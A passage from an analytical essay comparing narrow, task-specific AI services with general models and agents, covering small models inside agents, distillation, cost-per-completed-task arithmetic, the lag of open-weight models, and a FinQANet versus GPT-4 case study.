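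Specialised strategies remained useful after o3 because they can raise a general model's performance where the model alone falls short. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, generated a large number of programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked them and submitted programs from the different groups in turn. With this system, gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. The method closely resembles o1-ioi's, but gpt-oss-120b had no special training for the contest.

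In all these cases a general system overtook a narrow one, but the cases don't show how often that happens. Companies have good reasons to publish results in which their newest general model wins. The general models tested are also several generations old, so the scores don't show how small task-specific models compare with general agents in 2026. Even the financial results involve a general model rather than a general agent, because GPT-4 in 2023 answered prompts and did not choose its own steps.

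### Small models inside agents

A narrow service could find buyers by doing some of a general agent's work instead of replacing the agent. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025), the NVIDIA researchers who cite xLAM-2-8B, argue that small models should handle most of the calls that agents now send to large ones. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on ordinary consumer hardware, which in 2025 covered most models under 10 billion parameters.

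Belcak and colleagues argue that an agent uses only a small part of what its language model can do, because it repeats a few tasks, such as extracting a date or producing a correctly formatted command, and that a small model can learn those tasks. They estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model instead of one with 70 to 175 billion cuts delay, energy use and computation by a factor of 10 to 30. Developers can also adapt the smaller model in a few hours on a graphics processor.

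They describe how a firm could make the change:

1. Record the calls that the agent makes to its large model, and remove private information.
2. Group the calls into recurring tasks.
3. Choose a small model for each task and train it on the records, usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
4. Send those calls to the small models, and retrain them as the work changes.

The small model may learn by imitating the large model's answers, a method called distillation. It then starts out fairly good at the job, because the large model it competes with has supplied thousands of worked examples.

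Several of the examples that Belcak and colleagues give are weaker evidence than they seem. Some compare a new small model with an old large one. SmolLM2, for instance, matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, which shows that small models improve but not that they equal large models of the same age. Many of the models, including Microsoft's Phi series, are small general models, so their results are not evidence about narrow services. xLAM-2-8B is closer to a narrow service.

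One of the main objections Belcak and colleagues discuss is that a large model should beat a small one of the same generation on any language task, because performance rises with size. They reply that the studies behind this claim compare models with the same design and don't allow for training on the task. The BERT and CRF results support that reply, since far smaller systems trained for the task beat GPT-4.

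Another objection is that large models connect ideas across languages and subjects in ways that small ones can't. Belcak and colleagues answer that agents break hard problems into steps so simple that this ability matters little. But each extra step is another chance to fail, so small differences in accuracy on simple steps can add up to large differences on whole tasks. If a task has 20 steps and one failure spoils it, a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete 67 per cent of tasks, while one that is right 99.5 per cent of the time will complete 90 per cent.

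They take the objection about cost most seriously, and accept that the question is still open. A provider of a popular general model can keep its servers busy with requests from many customers, while a service with one use may leave its servers idle. A small model that is 10 to 30 times cheaper at full load loses that advantage if its servers' utilization rate is only a tenth to a thirtieth of the general provider's. The firm also needs staff to run the servers, a cost that simple comparisons often leave out.

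Mistakes can cost more than computing. Let c be the price of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds and F the cost of having a person put a failure right. The average cost of a completed task is

c + (1 − p) × F.

Suppose a small model costs 0.1 cents an attempt and succeeds 85 per cent of the time, while a large one costs 2 cents and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The two cost the same per completed task when a failure costs 19 cents to fix, which is about 34 seconds of work for a clerk paid $20 an hour. If fixing a failure takes longer, the large model is cheaper overall, even though each attempt costs 20 times as much. Small models therefore have the best chance where they are nearly as accurate as large ones, or where software can catch and repeat a failed attempt without anyone's help.

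### Cheap models that are not narrow

People often use the lag of open-weight models as a guide to how narrow services will perform. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are often cheaper to use because many companies can compete to host them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

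The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (reported in September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber security (reported in October).

These figures describe cheap general models on an index that averages over many tasks, so they can't show how a service tuned for one task compares with the best general model on that task. They do indicate how far behind a developer starts when building a narrow service on an open-weight model.

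Specialisation then has to make up the difference. Suppose that training and engineering for one task improve performance on it as much as ten months of general progress would. A service built on a model four months behind would start out six months ahead of the best general model on that task, and would lose that lead after six months unless its developer rebuilt it on a newer base. If specialisation were worth only three months, the service would start out behind and stay behind. The same firm could therefore produce a strong newcomer for one task and a weak one for another.

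The lag also differs from the popular pattern in which a technology starts out weak and then overtakes its rival. An open-weight model that stays four months behind the leading model matches each level of performance the leader has reached, but never overtakes it. It can still take customers with modest needs, as small disk drives did. A customer satisfied with January's best model has no reason to pay more in May if a cheaper model then does the same work.

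### One task under three measures

For answering questions about company accounts, whether the newcomer starts out worse depends on what a buyer measures. In early 2023, FinQANet was the dominant technology and GPT-4 was the newcomer. The main measure is the success rate, the share of questions answered correctly, because an analyst who asks how fast profits grew has little use for a quick wrong answer. People with financial expertise answered 91 per cent correctly on the same test.

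The costs and speeds below are rough estimates. They assume that each question and its page of accounts took 1,000 tokens, at 3 cents per thousand, and GPT-4's reasoning another 300, at 6 cents per thousand. They also assume that GPT-4 produced about 25 tokens a second, that FinQANet cost almost nothing to run, and that correcting each error took $5 of an analyst's time.

| Measure | FinQANet | GPT-4 | GPT-4 entered |
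|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69% | 78% | Above |
| Price of one attempt | Close to zero | About 5 cents | Below |
| Cost per completed task | About $1.56 | About $1.15 | Above |
| Speed | Under a second | About 12 seconds | Below |

GPT-4 started out better than the narrow system on the main measure. Its nine-point lead was about five times the margin that chance would typically produce in a test of 1,147 questions. But GPT-4 had this lead only when prompted to write out its reasoning. In the simplest test, without that prompt, the two systems were level.

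GPT-4 cost less per completed task than FinQANet if correcting an error cost more than about 53 cents, and more if corrections were cheaper than that. A bank whose analysts check every figure would probably prefer GPT-4, while a website that shows rough estimates to thousands of visitors might prefer FinQANet, especially since it also answered faster.

If FinQANet had been the newcomer, every verdict in the last column would be reversed. It would have started out worse on success rate and cost per completed task, but better on price and speed. This resembles the cheaper but worse newcomer in Christensen's theory, and it is roughly what people have in mind when they expect narrow services to start out worse. That pattern fits this task fairly well, but not headline sorting, where BERT was better on accuracy, price and probably speed.

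### Why the record of older technologies transfers poorly

Only four of Sood and Tellis's 36 technologies were cheaper than the dominant technology at entry, and at most two were both cheaper and worse, so the historical record provides little basis for forecasting the early performance of cheap AI services. It would be safer to ask whether some buyers care more about price or speed than about success rate.

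Sood and Tellis also counted only technologies that rested on their own scientific principle. By that standard, BERT, GPT-4, o1-ioi and o3 are closer to different designs of one technology than to different technologies, because all four are neural networks. The CRF is an exception because it is not a neural network. Comparing LEDs with discharge lamps is therefore different from comparing a general model with a small one that a firm has tuned for customer emails.

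Distillation makes the comparison harder still, because a developer can train a narrow service on a general model's answers, whereas nobody could make a better LED by copying the light of an incandescent bulb. This should bring the service's starting performance close to the general model's, but the service will also copy the model's mistakes, which limits how far it can improve by imitation alone. To get ahead, the developer needs something else, such as examples labelled by people or a way to check answers automatically, as OpenAI had for programming. The general model's owner may also forbid customers to train competing models on its output, a kind of control that lamp makers never had over their rivals.

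Entry dates are less clear for AI than for lamps or printers. Bloomberg's model is known from a paper, and o1-ioi was a contest entry, so neither had a first commercial sale in the ordinary sense. General models change while they are on sale, so Li and colleagues had to specify that they used the versions available on 7 July 2023. OpenAI tested early versions of o3 before its release, and used a later version for the Olympiad than for CodeForces. Because performance can change within weeks, a service might be worse than its rival if it entered one month and better if it entered the next, without either company announcing a new product.

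The pace also differs. The lamps that swapped places took almost twenty years to do so, while o3 overtook o1-ioi within months. A researcher could reuse the formula for when one technology overtakes another, but not the growth rates or waiting times from the older markets.

A general agent can also use the service that competes with it. Gwern's point that agents can do whatever tools do applies here, because an agent that can call BERT doesn't have to sort every headline itself. If it passed 90 per cent of the headlines to BERT and sorted the rest with GPT-4, it would average about 94 instead of GPT-4's 86, taking the scores as rough success rates. Drexler's coordinating services would work in much the same way, as would the mixed systems that Belcak and colleagues recommend, in which a large model directs small ones.

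Old industries had hybrids as well, such as sailing ships with steam engines, but building one meant redesigning the ship. To use a narrow service, an agent needs only a connection to it and a reason to choose it. The agent's developer then decides which services to call, and users may never learn which one did the work. A company that sells headline sorting would compete mainly with other sorting services on price and reliability, and could lose the business if the developer decided the general model could do the job well enough alone.
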